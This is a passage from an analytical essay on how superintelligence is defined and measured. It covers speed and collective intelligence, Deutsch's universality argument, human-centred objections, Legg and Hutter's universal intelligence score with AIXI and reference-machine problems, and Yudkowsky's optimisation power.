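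Speed and numbers help with different tasks. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when they can divide a task into parts and work on them simultaneously, though they still lose time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* tentatively concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective one can, at least as well. Groups might have an advantage in combining different knowledge and approaches, though a fast individual could also try different approaches in turn.

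Bostrom argues that the three forms are equivalent in the long run, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019) finds this odd for a mind that is merely fast. An accountant who ran at a thousand times normal speed would have a thousand years of thinking time in every calendar year to study AI, but that might not be enough if the accountant lacked some ability needed to design a better mind.

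### A country of geniuses

Amodei describes the AI he expects as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says this is plainly superintelligence, while the original poster says a superintelligence could do more than Amodei expects this AI to achieve.

Suppose the country consists of one million copies of an AI, each as capable as a human expert and ten times as fast. Together they do ten million expert-years of work in a calendar year. A group of 10,000 experts working for ten years does 100,000 expert-years of work. If the work can be divided perfectly among them, the copies finish it in a hundredth of a year, or 3.65 days.

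If the project is instead a ten-year chain of steps, each of which must be finished before the next can start, the copies need a full year. Only their speed helps, so a million copies would take as long as one.

Most real projects fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the experts spend nine of their ten years on work that can be divided perfectly and one year on steps that must be done in sequence. The copies finish the divisible work in a little over three days and the sequential steps in about 37, for a total of about 40 days. Increasing the number of copies to ten million would save only three days, while doubling their speed would save twenty.

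The country of geniuses meets the time requirement set by Genewein and colleagues. It needs less than four days for perfectly divisible work and exactly a tenth of the experts' time for the chain. With 50,000 experts instead of 10,000, the divisible work would still take only 18 days. But Genewein and colleagues also require the machine to outperform the experts, and copies that are only as good as the experts might only reach the same result sooner, or get stuck at the same point. Against Ngo's standard, the copies do only one eight-hundredth as much work in a year as eight billion people, though most of those people could contribute little to a specialised problem.

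Faster thinking also doesn't shorten every wait in a project. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a mind that thinks ten times as fast still waits five years, unless it can find another way to get the answer. Amodei makes a similar point in an interview quoted in the LessWrong discussion, and doubts that a "Machine God" would be much better than 100 million geniuses at some problems in biology. His critics reply that nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data. If they are right, a higher-quality mind might avoid the trial altogether, while a million ordinary experts would be less likely to do so.

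### Whether many human-level minds are enough

The arithmetic holds only if a million minds are a million times as productive as one, but human groups rarely scale so well. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz notes that the world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in Mozart's time, but does not have 1,000 Mozarts. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames organisation, saying that scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce.

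These figures are weak evidence about productivity, because a list that names about the same number of great advances in every generation will show a decline per scientist whenever the number of scientists grows, however much they discover. Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), attributes the slowdown to the problems getting harder. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking several delicate layers without damaging any of them.

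If organisation is the bottleneck, copies of an AI have an advantage, because they can share memories and experience directly, while scientists have to read one another's papers. If the remaining problems are harder, the copies face the same problems as everyone else.

Many copies together may still lack an ability that none of them has individually. A thousand average chess players who discussed every move would probably lose to the world champion, because none of them would see what the champion sees. Some of them might improve with several years of study. A million median-level copies could likewise become much more capable over time if they can learn, but until then they may be superintelligent only at work that divides into steps a median person can do.

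A million expert-level copies have a stronger claim to superintelligence. If they could coordinate well and switch between fields, the group would be broader than any individual and faster than any existing organisation. It could reasonably count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even though no single member would be superintelligent. If coordination failed, the copies would get in one another's way.

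### Deutsch against quality superintelligence

Bostrom thinks that a mind could also be better than ours in ways other than speed or numbers. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being better at the things humans already do. He compares this gap with the one between humans and other animals. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates the book, Bostrom (2009) credits humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to strength or sharp teeth. He also compares the gap with the one between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. For example, some people function well in general but can't recognise a simple tune. All humans might similarly lack abilities that we have never missed because nobody has them.

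The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, rejects this possibility. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he explained why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. He starts from the claim that the brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Its hardware is therefore limited only by speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that a rival machine would use. If a person lacked a specialised brain circuit, an artificial device could replace it, because the circuit only performs computations.

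Deutsch also argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can help if we lack only speed or memory, as pencil and paper always have. If we lack something else, he argues, part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural.

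The argument about computation is strong, but a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Suppose a chess program chooses a move in one second by performing a billion simple steps. A person could work through the same steps on paper, at one per second, in about 32 years without sleep. They would find an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Similarly, a commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says he could have learned the symbol manipulations of logic in kindergarten but would have had no idea why he was doing them.

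Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism also seems too strong. An explanation might be natural but have so many interdependent parts that no human mind could track them all. He would say that a person could add more memory, and he may be right. But a person with enough added memory might be very different from any human alive today, which would change the human benchmark again. Deutsch compares machines with humans who can use any technology, while Genewein and colleagues allow only the technology of 2010. A machine that never exceeds what augmented humans could eventually do might still greatly exceed every person and organisation that exists when it is built.

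Patel objects that people already differ greatly in what they can do. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replies that when so many people are affected, the cause must be software, meaning what they have learned and want to learn, rather than a limit of their brains. Patel answers that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggests that something nobody has identified or controlled for could explain the similarity. Patel's explanation, that some people's brains work better than others', is simpler.

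Even if Deutsch is right about the cause, differences in software can produce large differences in performance. He gives the example of an acquaintance, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will probably never want it enough to learn. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning, but a fluent speaker still far outperforms him. A machine could likewise outperform humans in nearly every domain, and it would then meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence even if humans could in principle have learned to do everything it does.

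## The objection that the term is human-centred

A definition of superintelligence measures machines against a single species, whichever group of people it uses for comparison. Several writers consider this a mistake, though most of them criticise closely related terms rather than "superintelligence" itself.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and expects AI to teach us that human intelligence is "nothing special". He is arguing against the forecast that progress will accelerate once machines pass the human level. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon calls the term AGI "very anthropocentric" and compares giving up the human benchmark to the discovery that the Earth is not at the centre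 of the heavens.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this objection most directly in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call human-level intelligence a shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled" standard. They ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, aren't the standard instead, and they propose abandoning the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

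None of these writers sets out the argument against the word step by step, but their remarks suggest one:

1. Human performance sets the threshold for superintelligence.
2. Accidents of biology partly determine how well humans perform.
3. Nothing in the nature of intelligence changes at the human level.
4. So "superintelligence" marks where a system stands relative to us, and not a kind of mind.

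*Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay by Luke Muehlhauser, gives the clearest statement of the second premise, although Muehlhauser did not object to the term. The essay calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" set by such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. Muehlhauser uses these facts to argue that machines can go far beyond us, which is compatible with the objection to the term.

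Suppose evolution had given people a wider birth canal and better brains to go with it. A machine that outperforms us in nearly every domain might outperform those people in only half. The same machine would then be a superintelligence in our world but not in theirs.

Defenders of the term can accept this objection. Genewein and colleagues take "super" to mean simply above human intelligence, and they see no need for a very precise threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum. But defining the term relative to humans limits what anyone can infer from it. Whales and buses are both heavier than a horse but have little else in common. Superintelligences might also have little else in common, so a claim about what they would want or how they would behave needs support beyond the definition.

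People who call the term human-centred may mean that human performance is an arbitrary threshold, that human interests decide which tasks count, or that intelligence isn't a single scale on which anything could be "above" us. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

### An arbitrary threshold

A threshold can matter to people even if nothing special happens there. A river has no unusual property at a depth of four metres, but residents of a town with a four-metre flood wall have good reason to care about that depth, even if the council chose the wall's height only to fit its budget. Human ability protects people in a similar way, because nothing else on Earth can currently out-plan or outcompete them. They would lose that protection if a machine could, however accidental the level of human ability is.

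A relational term can also be used to state a fact. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, poisons dogs at doses that people hardly notice. "Poisonous" describes a substance's effect on whoever eats it, not a kind of chemical, but it is still a fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, and their owners need to know it.

These replies justify comparing machines with humans, but not necessarily in virtually all domains. Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *Human ≠ AGI* that an AI can be dangerous even if it is superior to humans in only "a few strategic domains".

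Another defence of the threshold is that it is not arbitrary. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy argues that some experts consider the human level special because of the Church-Turing thesis rather than bias. According to the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, an idealised computer. On this view, as on Deutsch's, humans are equivalent to a universal computer.

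This may be a real boundary, but it doesn't separate people from superintelligences. Both are on the same side of it, as is a cheap home computer from the 1980s if given unlimited memory. The boundary separates all three from simpler devices such as thermostats.

Walsh also considers the argument that humans are special because only we can build things that amplify our intelligence. He replies that this is circular, because we may not be clever enough to build an AI that could start a runaway process. Even if we are, the special point would be the ability to design such an AI. A machine could reach that point and still be very bad at poetry, so the point would differ from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

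### Tasks that people happen to care about

Bostrom's definition refers to "domains of interest", meaning domains that interest people. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on the same problem in intelligence tests. These tests include only tasks that people can do, and psychologists check them against things people value, such as success at school. The tests are therefore a poor way to find out what people can't do.

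Yampolskiy also quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun of something no human could learn. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, which processes the image partly by combining signals from nearby points. If someone cut these fibres and reconnected them in a fixed but random order, all the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun argues that nobody would ever learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. A computer program that made no assumptions about which points are neighbours would learn equally well from either arrangement.

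People can also be good at a task but bad at its opposite. When they try to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess. He is much better than other people, but the best computers are much better than he is, and a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard to write. The example shows how much our praise depends on the comparison. They suggest it also shows that Carlsen is "objectively" bad, but that judgement is itself a comparison, with computers instead of people.

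The paper, which LeCun co-wrote with three others, claims that humans aren't general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealised brain and the reply is about actual ones.

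Human interests may determine which abilities a definition of superintelligence covers, but whether a machine has those abilities is a matter of fact. A surveyor checks a house's roof because the buyers want to live there, but their interest doesn't affect whether the roof leaks. Similarly, people choose to care about medical diagnosis, but that choice doesn't affect whether a machine diagnoses better than doctors.

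A list of tasks that favours nobody may also be impossible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any attempt to sort and weight every possible task without bias would either fail or produce many different lists, all equally plausible and arbitrary. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), which is sceptical about superintelligence for other reasons, supports a human-centred list. It argues that a system could help with poverty or climate change only if it could deal with human problems in the human world, and quickly enough to be useful.

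This defence works less well for abilities that no person has but that still affect people. Yampolskiy lists several that narrow AI systems already had in 2020, including working out passwords from the sound of typing and estimating what someone's face looks like from their DNA. A list based on human skills would omit both, even though people can lose as much money when a machine works out their bank password as when a human thief steals it.

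### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, instead of AGI. They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. Echolocation could be one. They propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

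SAI differs from Bostrom's superintelligence because it concerns what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. A newly built machine that knew nothing about surgery could qualify as SAI if it were able to learn, but it would not yet be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The definition of SAI also sets no time limit, so a machine that needed a thousand years to surpass human surgeons would still satisfy its wording, although it would do very badly on the proposed measure.

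SAI remains human-centred in most of the ways that critics complain about. It still requires a system to be able to exceed humans at everything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues say that comparing progress specifically with human intelligence is the wrong approach, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. They extend the list of tasks beyond human abilities, but only to tasks that have "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, both of which depend on people.

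Measuring the speed of learning also leaves the problem of how to combine different tasks. Suppose one system needs an hour to surpass humans at chess and 400 hours at surgery, while another needs 30 hours for each. The second learns faster on an ordinary average (30 hours against 200.5), but the first learns faster on a geometric average (20 hours against 30).

The argument for specialisation is also only a limited objection to the idea of superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to outperform humans, not specialised machines. Goldfeder and colleagues use the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning method is best for every problem, to argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. It could still outperform humans at both. A phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera and keeps worse time than an atomic clock,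 but it is better than any unaided person at recording a scene or telling the time.

### Whether intelligence is a single line

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He likens the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old belief in a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, which is mistaken because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

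Kelly challenges anyone who believes in a ladder of intelligence to rank eight animals on it, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but is much worse than people at other things. He expects AI to produce many unfamiliar types of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more cautious version of the argument. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no obviously correct way to weight them, so a system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and very differently under another that is about equally plausible.

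They don't think IQ tests solve the problem. In humans, a high score may indicate wider abilities, but language models can score above the human average without having those abilities. Psychologists use a general factor, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took a more favourable view, asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether *g* might measure something that still makes sense well beyond the human maximum. It might, but a pattern among people is weak evidence about machines that work very differently.

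Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, however. If a machine is better than humans on every dimension that matters, it comes out ahead however anyone weights the dimensions. In this invented example, only three abilities matter:

| | Medicine | Engineering | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% weight on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
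| Machine A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| Machine B | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 35 |

Machine A beats the human under both weightings, and would under any other. Machine B wins with equal weights but loses when persuasion counts for 80%. Kelly's objection applies only to Machine B, because there may be no fact about whether it is smarter than the human overall.

"Virtually all" is a little weaker than "all", so the weights can still occasionally matter for a superintelligence. The machine based on Sotos's diagram scores 90 in 17 domains and 20 in the other three, against a human score of 50. It falls behind the human only if its three weak domains count for more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the total.

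Comparisons can also fail within one domain. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* notes that it isn't always clear what "superhuman" means in non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Suppose one negotiator always wins 60% of a £100 deal, while another raises the deal's value to £110 but takes only half. The first gets £60 and leaves the other party £40, while the second gets £55 and leaves the other party £55. Which negotiator is better depends on the goal of the negotiation.

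Some critics concede that a general superintelligence is conceivable. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* calls the single scale a "vast oversimplification", but accepts that a system with superlative abilities on every dimension is logically possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider superintelligence unlikely but not incoherent. They instead expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Today's jagged systems fit this description.

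They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI systems have different architectures. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI system could have different strengths and weaknesses from ours and still be better at everything. If people scored between 30 and 60 on various tasks and a machine scored between 70 and 100, they might be best at completely different tasks, but the machine would still score higher on all of them.

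Kelly similarly predicts that no single AI will outperform us at everything we do. He observes that machines can beat people at physical feats such as running and lifting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is a reasonable argument about what engineers are likely to build. Kelly also has to understand the phrase "better than humans at everything" to deny that any machine will fit it, so the phrase is meaningful.

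The multidimensional view is a stronger objection to claims about amounts of intelligence. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity to plot. The claim that an AI will become ten times as intelligent as a person also requires such a quantity, but the claim that it will outperform people at nearly everything doesn't.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept some human-centred vocabulary. Their preferred terms, "familiar" and "strange" intelligence, describe how closely a mind resembles ours, and they say so openly. By that standard, "superintelligence" would be less misleading if people consistently said whom it was superior to.

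### Bats and chimpanzees

A machine could beat people at everything they value and still be unable to do things that other animals find easy, such as navigating by echolocation like a bat or remembering thousands of acorns like a squirrel. It would still be a superintelligence if "domains of interest" means domains that interest people. Its failures wouldn't put it behind people, because they can't do those things either.

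A machine may no longer count as superintelligent if the list of domains is drawn up without regard to human interests. Suppose the list has 20 human domains, in which the machine leads, and 30 animal ones, in which it and humans both fail. The machine is never behind people, but it is ahead of them in only 40% of domains, far from "virtually all". Whether it counts as superintelligent therefore depends on the words "of interest". The machine is the same whichever list is used, so people would have just as much reason to worry about it.

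A similar definition centred on chimpanzees might require an intellect to greatly exceed chimpanzees in virtually all domains of interest to them, presumably including finding ripe fruit, keeping track of alliances, building nests and noticing leopards. A person with no experience of living in a forest would do badly at most of these, so humans might not count as superintelligent under that definition.

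In *What are some posthumanist more than human approaches to …*, a LessWrong contributor questions the assumption that greater intelligence only ever adds abilities. The accountant, for example, can do many things that a chimpanzee can't but would struggle to feed herself. After a few years of practice, she might surpass the chimpanzee at much of what it now does better. A definition based on what a mind can learn, like SAI, would therefore give the chimpanzee a better warning about humans than one based on current performance.

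Either definition could still overlook the abilities that have affected chimpanzees most. Farming, metalworking and property law don't interest a chimpanzee, but they help determine how much forest it has left. The chimpanzee would be right to compare humans with its own species, because chimpanzees are the ones who lose the forest, but it would be wrong to list only the things that chimpanzees do. People could avoid the same mistake by taking "domains of interest" to include anything that could affect their interests, but they couldn't test a machine for abilities that nobody has thought of.

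## Scoring intelligence without a human yardstick

A score wouldn't depend on anyone's interests if it covered every possible task, including the ones nobody has thought of. Legg and Hutter proposed such a score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to put people, dogs, flies and robots on one scale, which IQ couldn't do because it only compares people with other people. They started from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gave each part a mathematical meaning.

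### Environments and rewards

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and then chooses an action. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do in training a dog. Every agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns a reward varies between environments. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described this way.

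Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A player who always guesses one can expect a total of 0.5, and one who always guesses two can expect 0.25.

The rewards shrink in this version because the total in any environment must never exceed 1. Without a limit, both players could collect infinite totals in an endless game, and the totals wouldn't show which player was better. The limit also means Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how patient an agent should be, because each environment's rewards already determine how much early success counts.

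They include every environment that is computable, meaning that a program could work out its responses, or at least the odds of each one. Known physics seems to be computable in this sense, so the real world probably qualifies.

### Simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a score can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a trillion random digits, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that lists them all, so their complexity is high.

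An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves its weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it, and the sum covers all computable environments.

Here is how it would work if there were only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
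|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.625, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875. A is ahead because it does better in the simplest environment, although B does better in the other two.

The weights fall quickly as programs get longer. If the shortest program for one environment is 100 bits longer than the program for another, about a dozen typed characters, the first environment's weight is about 10^30 times smaller. Any single complicated task, such as running a hospital, therefore has almost no direct effect on the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The crude program can exploit simple patterns in many environments,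 while Deep Blue can only play chess.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but nobody would mark 58 as correct. Legg and Hutter argue that the score has to give simple environments more weight in order to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems reasonable, since someone could prefer simple explanations and still think that success in a complicated environment deserves just as much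 credit.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had earlier described an agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely. It updates these probabilities after each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every environment that is still possible, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

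Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI gets the highest weighted average reward across environments, but not the most reward in every environment. AIXI also starts with no experience, so anyone comparing it with a trained language model should first give it the same training data.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the most intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. Any sensible player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would presumably say yes. Legg and Hutter don't count this against it, because they think an intelligent agent should do what is most likely to succeed given what it knows.

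### Why nobody can compute the score

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a 50-bit program that outputs a string shows that the string's complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, we would have to run every shorter program and check that none outputs the same string, but some of those programs never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

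Better hardware wouldn't remove this obstacle. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, even one involving quantum computers or black holes. The physical limits on a real machine's speed and memory are a separate obstacle. They would also rule out AIXI, since its calculations would be hopelessly long even if someone supplied all the complexities.

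Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but a definition based on a fixed set of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the score as a definition, but it gives examiners no way to tell whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

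An examiner could estimate the score by testing agents in a sample of environments. In the three-environment example, A leads by 0.0375. The weights of all environments can't add up to more than 1, so any others could have a combined weight of up to 0.125. At that weight, B would overtake A if its average reward in them were more than 0.3 higher than A's. Even a perfect test of the three simplest environments might therefore rank the agents wrongly.

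*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and accepts that building a practical test from it isn't straightforward. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a version that counts a program's running time as well as its length would make it computable. An earlier test, the C-Test, does this with letter puzzles. In an easier puzzle, the letter after a, d, g, j is m. In a harder one, the letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x is g, because two sequences alternate. People have taken the C-Test with sensible results, but it only tests how well they spot patterns, while universal intelligence also depends on how well an agent acts.

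### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for drawing circles needs only a few characters to draw one, while another might need several lines. To define Kolmogorov complexity, someone has to choose a reference machine, which serves as the language. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", but they concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

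In the example, suppose another reference machine has a very short program for the third environment and a longer one for the first, so that their complexities swap. The weights are now 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Agent A scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.325, and agent B scores 0.0625 + 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.7375. B now scores more than twice as high as A, although neither agent has changed.

Any reference machine can run programs written for any other if it first gets a translating program, so switching machines changes complexities by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless for this reason, but each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of two. The swap changed no complexity by more than two bits, but it multiplied one weight by four and divided another by four. A difference of 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

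Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the problem can get. For any fixed way of behaving, they construct a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to one environment, in which an agent that ever departs from that behaviour gets no further reward. An AIXI that uses this machine to judge what is likely will stick to the behaviour to avoid that risk, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. For example, it might keep predicting only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

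An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. For every computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine also gives a score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

A machine that beats humans at every task on a list scores higher under any weighting of the tasks, but no machine can beat humans in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can match another in every environment and beat it in at least one. Wherever two agents behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment rewards what the second does and penalises what the first does. The game with the $10 notes is one such environment, because it favours the dim player over the sensible one. A superintelligence would also do worse than people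 in some computable environments, so whether it scores higher overall always depends on the weights.

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are simple or natural. One approach was to compare how easily universal machines can simulate one another, in the hope that some would stand out, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Rejecting any machine under which doing nothing scores near the top seems sensible, but it would mean using our existing view of intelligence to choose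 the score.

### A scale with no step at which superintelligence begins

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, put AIXI at the upper end of their continuum of intelligence. AIXI's score is below 1, since no agent can earn anything in an environment that never gives a reward. No computable agent can match that score, but Leike and Hutter prove that some come arbitrarily close. Even a lookup table would do so if it listed AIXI's actions for enough of the early rounds, though the proof shows only that such a table exists, not how to fill it in.

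This scale has no threshold for superintelligence, and nobody knows where humans fall on it. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. If so, a program could score higher than people and still be unable to hold a conversation.

Someone could set the threshold at 90% of AIXI's score. This wouldn't refer to humans, but 90% would be arbitrary, nobody could calculate whether a system had reached it, and the result could change with the choice of reference machine.

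Genewein and colleagues still set their thresholds by comparing machines with people, and don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give those tasks more weight. Either change would bring the score closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but would also reintroduce the human interests it was meant to exclude.

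The scale may not be continuous either. Leike and Hutter describe weights that give 99.9% of the total to one environment, where the agent's first action leads to either full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The gap depends only on that first action, which shows very little about an agent's intelligence.

### Optimisation power

Universal intelligence ignores the resources an agent uses. Two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one runs on a watch battery and the other needs a power station. Legg and Hutter defend this by saying that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Yudkowsky disagrees, and his alternative takes resources into account.

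He set out the first part of it in a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, then divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved by the total number. This gives the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that chance. Achieving the best of a million possible outcomes takes about 20 bits.

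For example, a manager has 1,024 possible staff rosters to choose from and picks one that only seven others beat. Counting her choice, eight rosters, or one in 128, are at least that good, so she has exerted 7 bits of optimisation power.

The number depends on how people count the outcomes. If someone treats most of the bad rosters as the same and counts only 32 different rosters in total, the same eight are now one in four and the manager's 7 bits become 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, also assumes a default, which is how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Someone has to choose this default too. A good roster is much less of an achievement if the office software would have produced a similar one anyway.

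An observer also has to work out what the agent wants. A stone that rolls down a hill might stop in any of 1,024 places. If the observer decides afterwards that the stone wanted to stop where it did, the stone scores 10 bits, more than the manager. Observers can avoid this mistake by specifying the agent's preferences in advance, but this is difficult with a machine whose aims nobody knows.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources the agent used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the agent, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. If the manager found her roster in one hour and a colleague took seven hours to find one just as good, she gets 7 bits per hour and he gets 1. But if she used a large computer and he used a pencil, somebody has to decide how much computing should count as equal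 to an hour of his time. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* adds that what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goal, because using something up only counts against the agent if it could have used that thing for something else it wanted.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

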